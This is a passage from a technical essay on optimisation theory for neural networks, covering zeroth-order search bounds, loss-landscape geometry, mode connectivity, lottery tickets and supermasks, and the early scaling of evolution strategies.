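In linear regression, the sum of the curvatures is the average squared length of the inputs. If we scale every input to length 1, the sum can't exceed 1, however many parameters there are. Yue and colleagues proved that the random method's guarantee then doesn't depend on d.

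Their results for general smooth losses are weaker. For convex ones, with the extra assumption that curvature changes gradually, the number of queries is at most about

ED × ε^(−1/2) + d × ε^(−2/7)

where ED is their measure with α = 1/2. The best previous bound was d × ε^(−1/2). For ε equal to one millionth, the term containing d falls from 1,000 × d to about 52 × d. This is a real improvement, but with 7 billion parameters it is still enormous.

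*Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) considers a more extreme case, in which the loss varies in only k directions and is flat in the rest. The method tries random steps of several lengths and keeps the best result. A random step of suitable length has a constant chance of reducing the gap between the loss and its minimum by a fraction 1/(5kQ), where Q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature among the k directions. The total number of trials depends on d only through its logarithm.

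If the loss depends on only k of the d directions in parameter space, a search that adds Gaussian noise in all d behaves as if the other directions didn't exist, because the noise is also Gaussian within those k. This works without identifying which k directions matter. On a spherical loss that depends on 200 directions, halving the distance to the minimum would take about 700 trials, whether the network had 10,000 parameters or 7 billion.

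Real losses are unlikely to be perfectly flat in the other directions. Golovin and colleagues therefore added a second function that could vary in every direction but never exceeded a small size δ. Their guarantee of fast progress still holds as long as the gap to the minimum is at least 60δkQ. If k is 200, Q is 10 and δ is one millionth, the guarantee holds until the gap falls below 0.12. After that, the other directions may start to affect the search.

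They also proved that changing the distribution of the noise can't remove the dependence on dimension when all directions matter. For any noise that favours no direction, there are starting points from which a single trial almost certainly reduces the gap by no more than about 1/(dQ), up to logarithms. Avoiding the dependence on dimension requires a loss with a suitable shape.

### Why the theorems do not settle the case of neural networks

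The loss of a neural network generally isn't convex, so the convex guarantees don't apply to it directly. Golovin and colleagues' guarantees also cover any loss that becomes a suitable convex one when we stretch or compress its scale, because a keep-the-better search uses only the ranking of the scores. Nesterov also proved a bound for smooth losses that aren't convex, again with a factor of d, but it only guarantees finding a point where the gradient is small, which could be a poor solution.

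The lower bounds are also worst-case results, meaning that every score-only method does badly on some loss in the class but may do well on many others. Zhang and colleagues made their losses hard by choosing hidden directions at random, whereas a network's loss comes from data and an architecture that people chose to make training work.

A search over billions of parameters could be much faster than the worst case if the effective dimension is small. Measurements on language models can test whether it is. A small effective dimension around a trained network wouldn't guarantee a small one around random weights, because the curvature of the loss can change as the parameters move.

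## Whether the shape of the loss landscape makes training easy

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so gradient descent could end in a local minimum where the loss is far higher than at the best solution. If it did, it would hardly matter how little computation the gradient took.

The loss landscape is the graph of the loss over all parameter settings. Researchers long expected it to be full of poor local minima that would trap gradient descent. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Kawaguchi (2016) recalls in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that such worries led many researchers to prefer models with convex losses, but large networks turned out to train well anyway.

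### Minima and saddle points

Gradient descent stops at a critical point, where every slope is zero. The loss rises in every direction from a local minimum, while from a saddle point it rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, the function 5x² − y² has a saddle point at x = y = 0 because moving along x raises its value and moving along y lowers it.

With d parameters, the Hessian gives d curvatures at each critical point, and if any of them is negative, the point is not a minimum. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, a critical point would be a minimum with probability 1/2^d. That is one in four with two parameters and about one in 10^30 with a hundred.

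The curvatures of a real function aren't independent of one another. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) bases its argument on results from physics about random Gaussian functions, which are smooth random surfaces. At a critical point of such a function, the curvatures follow a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the point's height. At high critical points, many curvatures are negative, while at the lowest point the whole distribution is above zero. In such a function, high critical points are therefore almost certainly saddles, and nearly all local minima are about as low as the best one.

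A network's loss might not behave like a random surface. Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They located critical points with Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so the method moves toward saddles, which makes it bad for training but useful for finding saddles. As the theory predicted, points with a higher loss had a larger share of negative curvatures. The distribution of curvatures wasn't quite a semicircle, though, and had a large peak at zero.

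That peak matters because near a saddle the length of a gradient step is proportional to the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, the distance from the saddle grows by 10% per step and doubles in about seven steps. With a curvature of −0.001, doubling takes about 6,900 steps. A plateau this long is easy to mistake for a local minimum. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles were the main obstacle to training. They proposed dividing each slope by the absolute value of the curvature, which lengthens the step where the curvature is small without reversing its direction.

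### A band of good minima

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the random surface from the network itself. They wrote the output as a sum over every path from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way, provided that all the ReLUs on it are switched on. They then made several simplifying assumptions:

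- Every path has its own random input, independent of the others. In a real network, many paths share an input.
- Every path is switched on with the same probability, whatever the input is.
- The network has relatively few distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections.
- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed total.

With these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Mathematicians had already worked out where the critical points of this energy lie. In a large system, all critical points with few or no downhill directions fall in a narrow band just above the lowest value, and any critical point above the band is a saddle with many downhill directions. For a network with three layers of weights, the formulas give a lowest value of about −1.657Λ and a top of the band at −1.633Λ, where Λ grows with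 the size of the network and an average setting of the weights has a value of zero. The worst minimum in the band is therefore nearly 99% as deep as the best.

The experiments were consistent with this theory. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with a hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The small networks often ended in poor minima, while the losses of the large ones clustered closely. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500. Finding the very lowest training loss therefore mattered less in a larger network, and according to the theory it would take exponentially long anyway.

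They also compared SGD with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the loss worse. Because simulated annealing computes no gradients, it tends not to get trapped at high saddles as some gradient methods might. SGD did at least as well. But the largest digit network had only about 55,000 weights, so these experiments are weak evidence about networks with billions.

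Kawaguchi's criticism of the theory is more serious. After all the simplifications, the loss has the same value whatever the network is supposed to learn, and the ReLUs no longer affect it. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the analysis beyond ReLUs but still called the original assumptions "very strong". The spin glass is best treated as an analogy that happened to predict some experimental results correctly.

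### What theorems rule out

Kawaguchi proved a result with much weaker assumptions for deep linear networks, which have several layers but nothing like a ReLU between them. The smallest example multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If an input of 1 should give an output of 1, the loss is

½ (w₁w₂ − 1)²

The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the loss is ½ halfway between them, at (0, 0), so the loss is not convex. All slopes are zero at (0, 0), but that point is a saddle rather than a minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss.

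His theorem covers the squared error of linear networks of any depth and width, with mild conditions on the data. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. With one hidden layer, every saddle also has a direction of negative curvature. With more hidden layers, some saddles have none, and these can be much harder to leave. Adding a third weight to the example shows why. At (0, 0, 0), all the curvatures are zero as well as all the slopes. If every weight starts at the same small value and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent needs roughly this many steps to bring the weights up to 0.5:

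| Starting value | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 70 | 10,000 |

So a landscape without a single bad minimum can still be very slow to cross.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that Kawaguchi's theorem applies only to squared error. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) shows that deep linear networks also have no bad minima for any other loss that is convex and differentiable in the network's output, as long as the hidden layers are wide enough. If the loss has kinks, even linear networks can have bad minima.

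The more important restriction is linearity. A linear network can only compute what a single layer could, no matter how many layers it has. Kawaguchi extended his result to networks with ReLUs by assuming that each path switches on and off at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. He dropped most of the spin-glass assumptions, but the one he kept prevents ReLUs from responding differently to different inputs, which is their purpose.

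Without that assumption, bad minima are easy to construct. Suppose a single ReLU neuron with one weight w is again trained to output 1 from an input of 1. At w = −1, the output is 0 and stays there if w changes slightly. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes w, although w = 1 would give the correct output. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) cites both "Spurious local minima are common in two-layer relu neural networks" and "Gradient descent finds global minima of deep neural networks". Both can be right, because results of the second kind are about very wide networks.

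Width helps in the example too. If a hundred such neurons start with random weights, the chance that all of them are switched off is one in 10^30, and gradient descent can train any neuron that is on.

### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

The convergence results rest on a calculation about errors. Let eᵢ be the error on training example i. A gradient step changes every weight a little, and to a first approximation the errors become

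e′ = e − ηKe

The entry Kᵢⱼ of the matrix K measures how much the gradients of the outputs for examples i and j overlap. If all the eigenvalues of K are positive and the learning rate is small enough, every step shrinks the errors by at least a fixed fraction. For two examples with K = [2, 1; 1, 2], the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, each step shrinks the sum of the two errors to a tenth of its previous value and their difference to seven tenths, so after 20 steps less than a thousandth of either remains.

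The calculation fails for an ordinary network because K changes as the weights move. In a very wide network, each weight hardly has to move, because so many of them contribute to the change in the output. If a million weights contribute equally, each may need to change by only about a thousandth of its starting size. K then stays almost constant, and the training loss falls to zero.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the network's internal features hardly change either. Huang and Deng call this the "lazy" regime and distinguish it from the regime in which networks learn new features. A proof that lazy networks reach zero training loss therefore leaves out much of what practical networks do. Zero training loss also doesn't guarantee good performance on new data.

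Huang and Deng also describe a theorem by Nguyen that doesn't depend on lazy training. In a deep network with enough surplus parameters and piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLUs, any two settings with a loss below a given level are joined by a path that stays below that level. This rules out a hollow with walls all around it, but not a flat shelf. The single ReLU neuron satisfies the same condition, since the path from w = −1 to w = 1 never goes uphill, but gradient descent starting at w = −1 doesn't move because the path is flat there.

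### Low-loss curves between trained networks

Two research groups looked for such paths in working networks in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks from different random weights. They joined the two trained networks in each pair by a curve with fixed ends and one adjustable point in the middle. At each step they picked a random place on the curve, computed the gradient of the loss there, and used it to move the adjustable point.

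The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

| Network and dataset | Worse endpoint | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
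| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

An error of 90% on ten classes is no better than guessing. The straight line between two good networks can therefore pass through useless ones, while a simple curved path between them stays almost as good as the endpoints. In the two-weight example, too, the settings (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both fit perfectly and their midpoint has a loss of about 6.2, but the loss is zero all along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that joins them.

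Garipov and colleagues showed that the networks along their curves made usefully different mistakes, so the curves were not just flat paths created by rescaling weights in ways that leave the network's output unchanged. Averaging the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve worked as well as averaging those of the two endpoints.

They also tried a path made of two straight pieces, usually with similar results. The exception was the Wide ResNet, where test error reached 10.4% at one point along the path even though the training loss stayed low.

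In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) adapted a technique from chemistry for finding the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. Their version places a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, moves each intermediate network downhill at right angles to the chain, and adds more wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. They applied it to ten separately trained networks of each design. Along the paths between deep networks, test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

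The paths weren't perfectly flat. For one deep network on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.0008 at the endpoints to 0.0046 at the highest point between them. That is nearly six times as much, but the rise is tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3. These barriers were higher in shallow, narrow networks. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023), using a different method, also found that large networks generally have lower barriers than small ones.

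Draxler and colleagues offered an explanation for the effect of size. In the two-weight example, no path can lead from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) without w₁w₂ passing through zero, where the loss is ½. Adding a spare neuron, with two weights of its own and an output that is added to the first neuron's, makes a path with no such barrier possible. The spare's output gradually replaces the first neuron's, the first neuron's weights change sign while its output is zero, and then its output replaces the spare's. The loss stays at zero throughout. Only a network with spare neurons can be rearranged piece by piece in this way.

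Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many trained networks at once. All these experiments start from networks trained with gradients and use gradients to find the paths between them. They show that the solutions gradient methods reach are connected, but there could be isolated bad minima elsewhere that training seldom visits.

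### Straight paths and reordered neurons

In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained a network partway, then made two copies and trained each on different random batches. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), sharing the first epochs (passes through the training data) was enough for both copies to end in the same linearly connected region, where the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The early part of training therefore determines which region a large image network ends in.

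Another problem with separately trained networks is that their neurons come in no particular order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged but moves the network to a different point in parameter space. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,166 orderings. Suppose the first neuron in one network detects wheels and the second detects windows, while in another network the order is reversed. Averaging the weights gives two neurons that both respond to a mixture of wheels and windows.

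Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms that reorder the neurons of one network to match those of another before averaging their weights. After reordering, they could connect two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10 by a straight line in weight space with no loss barrier. They argued that many loss landscapes contain nearly a single basin if networks that differ only in the order of their neurons count as the same.

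Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out some of the claim's limits themselves, including a counterexample to the single-basin theory. Merging more than two networks is also harder. Their procedure for this matches each network to the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may lie outside any basin. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

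### Why SGD stays near one end of a path

In practice, SGD settles near one solution, even when low-loss paths join that solution to others and the noise in SGD's steps might be expected to make it drift along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains this by the curvature at right angles to the path.

A walker staggers from side to side along a valley whose floor is level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Each stagger takes the walker a little way up a wall. Where the walls are steep, the same stagger takes the walker higher, and the slope pushes the walker back towards the wider parts. On average, the effect is the same as if the floor had a height of T × ln(g), where g is the steepness of the walls and T is the strength of the noise, here the staggering. Where the walls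 are three times as steep as at the ends, this is equivalent to a hill about 1.1T high, which vanishes when there is no noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues built paths between Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the curvature rose sharply towards the middle, even where the loss was flat. They then started networks partway along a path and ran SGD, projecting each step back onto the path. The networks moved back to the nearer end, even though the loss was slightly higher there. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, which both make SGD's noise stronger, sped up the return. Without the projection, SGD left the path, so the experiment isolates the force along the path and doesn't reproduce ordinary training.

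### Good solutions without descent

The loss landscape may be so favourable that the search method hardly matters. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues tested this on small networks by guessing weights at random and keeping the networks that happened to fit the training data. These networks also did well on test data, so gradient descent can't be the only reason trained networks generalise to examples they haven't encountered.

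*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts the result but disputes the title Chiang and colleagues gave it, *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The result held with a different loss function, but it disappeared when an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions replaced the standard network. Random weights in a standard network tend to produce simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data usually fits new data as well, so the architecture would explain the result.

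Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a theorem along these lines for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network, with width w and depth d, could explain the data. Choose the weights of a much larger network, with width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on new data is then at most about

w × d × W × D / n

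For a small network of width 5 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 150,000. A classical guarantee would need a number of examples at least proportional to the large network's roughly 10 million weights. The bound is much better because the large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, and these outnumber the ways to fit the training data but get new data wrong.

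Both results are about networks that already fit the training data. Finding one by guessing quickly becomes infeasible as the number of examples grows. If each example has two possible answers and a random network gets each right half the time, independently, then fitting ten examples takes about 1,000 guesses and fitting 100 takes about 10^30. A bias toward simple functions improves the odds, but not nearly enough. Even if each guess had a 90% chance of being right on each example, independently, only about one in 10^46 would fit a thousand examples. Madhow and Wang say that their random learner is infeasible to run. Gradient descent can reach these solutions because each step builds on the progress of the last one.

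### What this means for search without gradients

An evolutionary search also builds on its own progress, so a landscape without traps should help it too, but saddles affect it differently. Suppose a network sits exactly on a saddle where the loss falls along two directions, rises equally steeply along k others, and is flat in the rest. A small random mutation lowers the loss only if its component along the two falling directions is longer than its component along all the rising ones. The chance of that is 2^(−k/2), or one in 32 for k = 10 and one in 10^30 for k = 200. Gradient descent doesn't move from the exact point either, but after the slightest displacement, each step shrinks the displacement along the rising directions and enlarges it along the falling ones. Slightly off the saddle, very short mutations succeed about half the time, but they make slow progress for the reasons given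 in the previous section.

Connected minima are of limited benefit to a population that uses crossover, which mixes the weights of two parents. If the parents developed separately, their neurons may be in different orders, and the offspring can be as useless as the networks at the midpoints of Garipov's straight lines. Parents with a recent common ancestor are less likely to have this problem, just as Frankle's copies could be averaged after a shared start to training.

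An evolution strategy is biased toward flat regions, much as noisy SGD is. On average, perturbations of size σ raise the loss by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, so the strategy avoids regions where that sum is large.

The usual reason for keeping a diverse population is that some members may escape poor minima where others get stuck. The evidence suggests that this matters most in small networks, where poor minima are common and the barriers between them are high. As networks grow, poor minima become rarer and barriers lower. Gradient descent benefits fully from this because computing a gradient takes the same number of passes at any size. A search that uses only scores also gets stuck less often, but it has more directions to explore, unless most of the added directions are flat.

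## Subnetworks that work before their weights are trained

Large networks may also be easier to train than small ones because they start with so many random weights that some small part probably has a useful combination by chance. Training may only need to bring out that part. The random starting weights would then be the blind variation and training would be the selection, which would make gradient descent look more like evolution.

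### The lottery ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, searched for such parts by pruning, which means removing weights by fixing them at zero. Engineers could already prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. But when they trained the pruned network again from new random weights, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin changed the starting point:

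1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network, and go back to the third step.

Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5%. The mask, a list of ones and zeros, records which weights survive. The surviving subnetwork is a winning ticket if it matches the original network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, ordinary networks with random weights contain such subnetworks.

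The tickets often did better than the full network:

| Network and dataset | Weights | Largest gain in test accuracy | Weights left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 266,000 | 0.3 points | 13.5% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 3.4 points | 4.6% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 3.5 points | 11.1% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 3.3 points | 26.4% |

To test whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights. With 21% of LeNet's weights left, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn network and was half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks fell below the original network's accuracy at about that size, while the tickets didn't until only about 3% of the weights remained.

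### Larger networks need a head start

The procedure failed on deeper networks at their usual learning rates. Frankle and Carbin found tickets in VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, only after adding warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training. In ResNet-18 they found tickets by lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, but these were about a percentage point less accurate than the full network trained at 0.1. Warmup with a rate of 0.03 closed that gap, but they never found tickets at 0.1.

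Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, solved the problem by rewinding the surviving weights to their values after a short period of training. For VGG-19, 100 steps out of about 112,000 were enough, and for ResNet-18, 500 out of 30,000. They could also remove 70% of ResNet-50's weights without reducing its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, if they rewound the rest to their values 4.4% of the way through training.

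They traced the failures to noise from the order of the training data. Two copies of a LeNet ticket, trained on the same data in different orders, ended 2.8 times closer together than two copies of a randomly pruned network. In the deeper networks, tickets reset to their original weights had no such advantage, but rewound tickets did. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports a similar pattern for straight paths between the copies.

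The lottery comparison fits less well with rewinding. After 4.4% of its training, ResNet-50 has gone through the whole ImageNet training set about four times, so its weights are no longer a random draw. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers also relied on rewinding to find tickets in Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

### Do the starting weights matter?

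Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, doubted that a pruned network needs its original weights. They mostly studied methods that remove whole channels, groups of weights that together form a filter. After this kind of pruning, networks trained from new random weights did as well as those that kept their trained weights. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning is often useful because of the smaller architecture it produces.

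They also tested Frankle and Carbin's claim directly. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50 after they removed 80% of its weights in one round:

| Initial learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The original weights helped only at the lower learning rate, which gave worse results anyway.

Frankle and Carbin replied that whether a pruned network can train from new random weights depends on how much of it is pruned. They confirmed that VGG-19 can do so after losing 80% of its weights. But with warmup they found winning tickets after removing up to 98.5%, and networks that small did much worse when their starting weights were redrawn. They suggested that a severely pruned network needs lucky starting weights, while one with plenty of spare weights can train from almost any.

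That would reconcile most of the results, though the two groups used different networks and training settings. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed the lack of an agreed experimental setting as a problem for the field.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that little about the starting weights matters except their signs. They set every surviving weight in a layer to the same magnitude, keeping only its original sign, and the networks trained as well as the original tickets. When they drew new values without preserving the signs, the networks trained worse.

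### Good subnetworks without weight training

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the pruned weights had mostly been shrinking during training. Setting them to zero therefore moves them in the direction training was already taking them. If so, a mask should improve a network even when nobody trains its weights, and it did. Zhou and colleagues called such masks supermasks. Guessing would get 10% on either dataset:

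| Method | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from a trained copy, original random weights | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Same, with each weight reduced to its sign | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Best mask learned by gradient descent | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary weight training | 97.7% | 78.3% |

In the third row, gradient descent adjusted each weight's probability of staying in the network, but never the weight itself.

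Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They began with a Wide ResNet-50 of 69 million weights, which had random signs and the same magnitude within each layer. Keeping 30% of the weights gave an untrained subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same accuracy as an ordinary trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights.

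Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. It computes the loss on a batch of images, runs a backward pass, and updates all the scores, including those of unused weights. Ordinary training and edge-popup make very similar updates to a connection between two neurons:

change in weight = −α × δ × z

change in score = −α × δ × z × w

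Here α is the learning rate, z is the output of the sending neuron, w is the weight, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving neuron's input. Backpropagation supplies δ in both cases. A score rises when its weight would push the receiving neuron in the direction that lowers the loss. (Choosing the top scores has no useful slope of its own, so the algorithm uses a stand-in called a straight-through estimator.)

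So the weights in these subnetworks are untrained, but gradient descent selected them. The masks in the first two rows of the table depend on gradients too, because they came from trained networks.

### How large the random network must be

Ramanujan's result suggests that a random network contains a good subnetwork if it is large enough. Malach and colleagues proved a version of this for fully connected ReLU networks in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function.

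The proof required an enormous width because it matched each target weight with a single random weight. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has about a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of a target such as 0.3, so a match takes about 100 draws. Getting within a millionth takes about a million draws.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, used sums of random weights instead, since the contributions of weights acting in parallel add up. Ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, and on average about six of these sum to within 0.01 of 0.3. With 25 numbers, about 13 of the 34 million subsets sum to within a millionth of 0.3.

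This reduces the extra width dramatically. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on accuracy:

| Proof | How many times wider than the target | For width 1,000 and depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | n⁴l² | 100 trillion |
| Orseau and colleagues | n × log(nl) | 9,200 |
| Pensia and colleagues | log(nl) | 9 |

Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic factor is close to optimal for two-layer networks. Part of the reason is that masking N weights can produce at most 2^N different networks, and there must be enough of them to approximate every target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) addresses the same question for attention, a central component of language models.

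These theorems show that a good mask exists, but they don't provide a quick way to find one. Pensia and colleagues note that finding one is NP-hard.

### Many good masks, and why they are hard to find

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. Each weight can be kept or removed, so the layer has 2^1,000,000 subnetworks, or about 10^301,030. About 10^265,000 of these keep exactly 30% of the weights.

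Ramanujan and colleagues used such numbers to explain why good subnetworks should exist. If each of S subnetworks has a small chance q of being good, the chance that none of them is good is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q were 10^−1,000, the layer would still have about 10^300,030 good subnetworks, but someone guessing masks at random would need about 10^1,000 guesses to find one. The number of guesses depends only on q, because a wider layer adds bad masks along with good ones.

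Guessing whole masks is the worst kind of blind search, though, since it can't build on partial success. Suppose a target network has 100 weights, and a separate group of ten random weights is available to match each one. Let exactly six of the 1,024 subsets in each group be good enough. A search could work in three ways:

| Method | Average trials for 100 target weights | For 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
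| Guess the whole mask each time | 10^223 | 10^2,200,000,000 |
| Redraw one group at a time, and keep the change if the total error falls | 90,000 | 3.6 trillion |
| Redraw every group at once, with a separate error for each | 900 | 3,600 |

The second method is blind variation with selection, and it makes the problem manageable for 100 weights. It still needs as many times more trials than the third as there are target weights, which is the same penalty that score-only methods pay in a round bowl. The third method also makes its changes blindly. It is faster only because it learns which groups improved, and backpropagation provides similar information for every weight. (Real networks are harder for all three methods, because their weights interact.)

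Even with gradients, finding small tickets takes a lot of computation. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, call the rewinding procedure "computationally prohibitive" and say faster methods that estimate each weight's importance lose accuracy. Their method treats choosing a mask as a combinatorial problem, but replaces the on-or-off choices with continuous ones. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) makes a similar substitution.

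### Random subsets of language models

In pretrained language models, choosing a subset of weights to train may require no search. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using rewards for answers that a program can check. They trained a random 1% of the weights and left the rest at their pretrained values.

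Nearly all of the 20 random masks tested matched or beat fine-tuning of the whole model on mathematics and sorting tasks. Any two masks shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. Performance held up fairly well with as few as 0.05% of the weights, or about 250,000 in the smaller model, but fell sharply at 0.01%. Training also collapsed more often than it did with the full set of weights.

The smaller model has about 10^12,000,000 possible 1% masks, and evidently a large share of them work. Adewuyi and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning needs to change the model in only a few directions, which almost any large enough set of weights can cover. They estimated 44 such directions for the sorting task.

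The other 99% of the model keeps working, so these subsets are not lottery tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning has few effective dimensions, but it doesn't test a search without gradients, because gradient descent still determined how the chosen weights changed. It also doesn't suggest that random subsets would be enough for pretraining. Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work on vision tasks in which random masks did worse than carefully pruned ones.

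### Training as selection

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not tested this. If they are right, large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could be well initialised.

Supermasks show that selection alone can achieve a great deal, but ordinary training seems to do more than select. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights, so training did not simply preserve their initial values. Selection alone is also less accurate on ImageNet, where the best untrained subnetwork of a Wide ResNet-50 reaches 73.3%, compared with 78.1% for the full network with trained weights. For the smaller ResNet-50, the figures are 68.6% and 76.1%.

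The selection also contains a lot of information. The signs of the weights in Ramanujan's network are random, so the subnetwork's ability to recognise photographs must come from the architecture and the mask. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold up to about 61 million bits. Many masks work, so not every bit has to be right, but the information in the bits that matter had to come from the training images, and edge-popup used gradients to extract it.

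Random weights aren't necessarily the obstacle for blind search. Variation can be completely blind if a method then evaluates each weight separately. A genetic algorithm could also search over masks and leave the weights unchanged, but it would get only one score per mask.

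## How far evolution strategies and genetic algorithms have scaled

Evolution strategies (ES) and genetic algorithms both get only one score per candidate, so the theory suggests that both should struggle as networks grow. Until 2025 the results mostly fit this prediction, and successful experiments stopped at a few million parameters. Since then researchers have used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. Published attempts to train language models from random weights with ES are still far smaller.

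### Video games and walking robots

Salimans and colleagues revived interest in evolution strategies (ES) in 2017 by testing them on 51 Atari video games and several simulated robots. These are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a network learns from rewards instead of being shown the right moves. Backpropagation can't pass through the game, so gradient-based methods also have to estimate their gradients from noisy trials. ES is therefore at less of a disadvantage here than on a problem with an exact gradient.

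The main comparison on Atari was with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time. ES trained on a billion frames of each game and A3C on 320 million, which took about the same amount of network computation because ES needs no backward pass and no running estimate of future reward. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Some of the differences were very large. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, and 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552.

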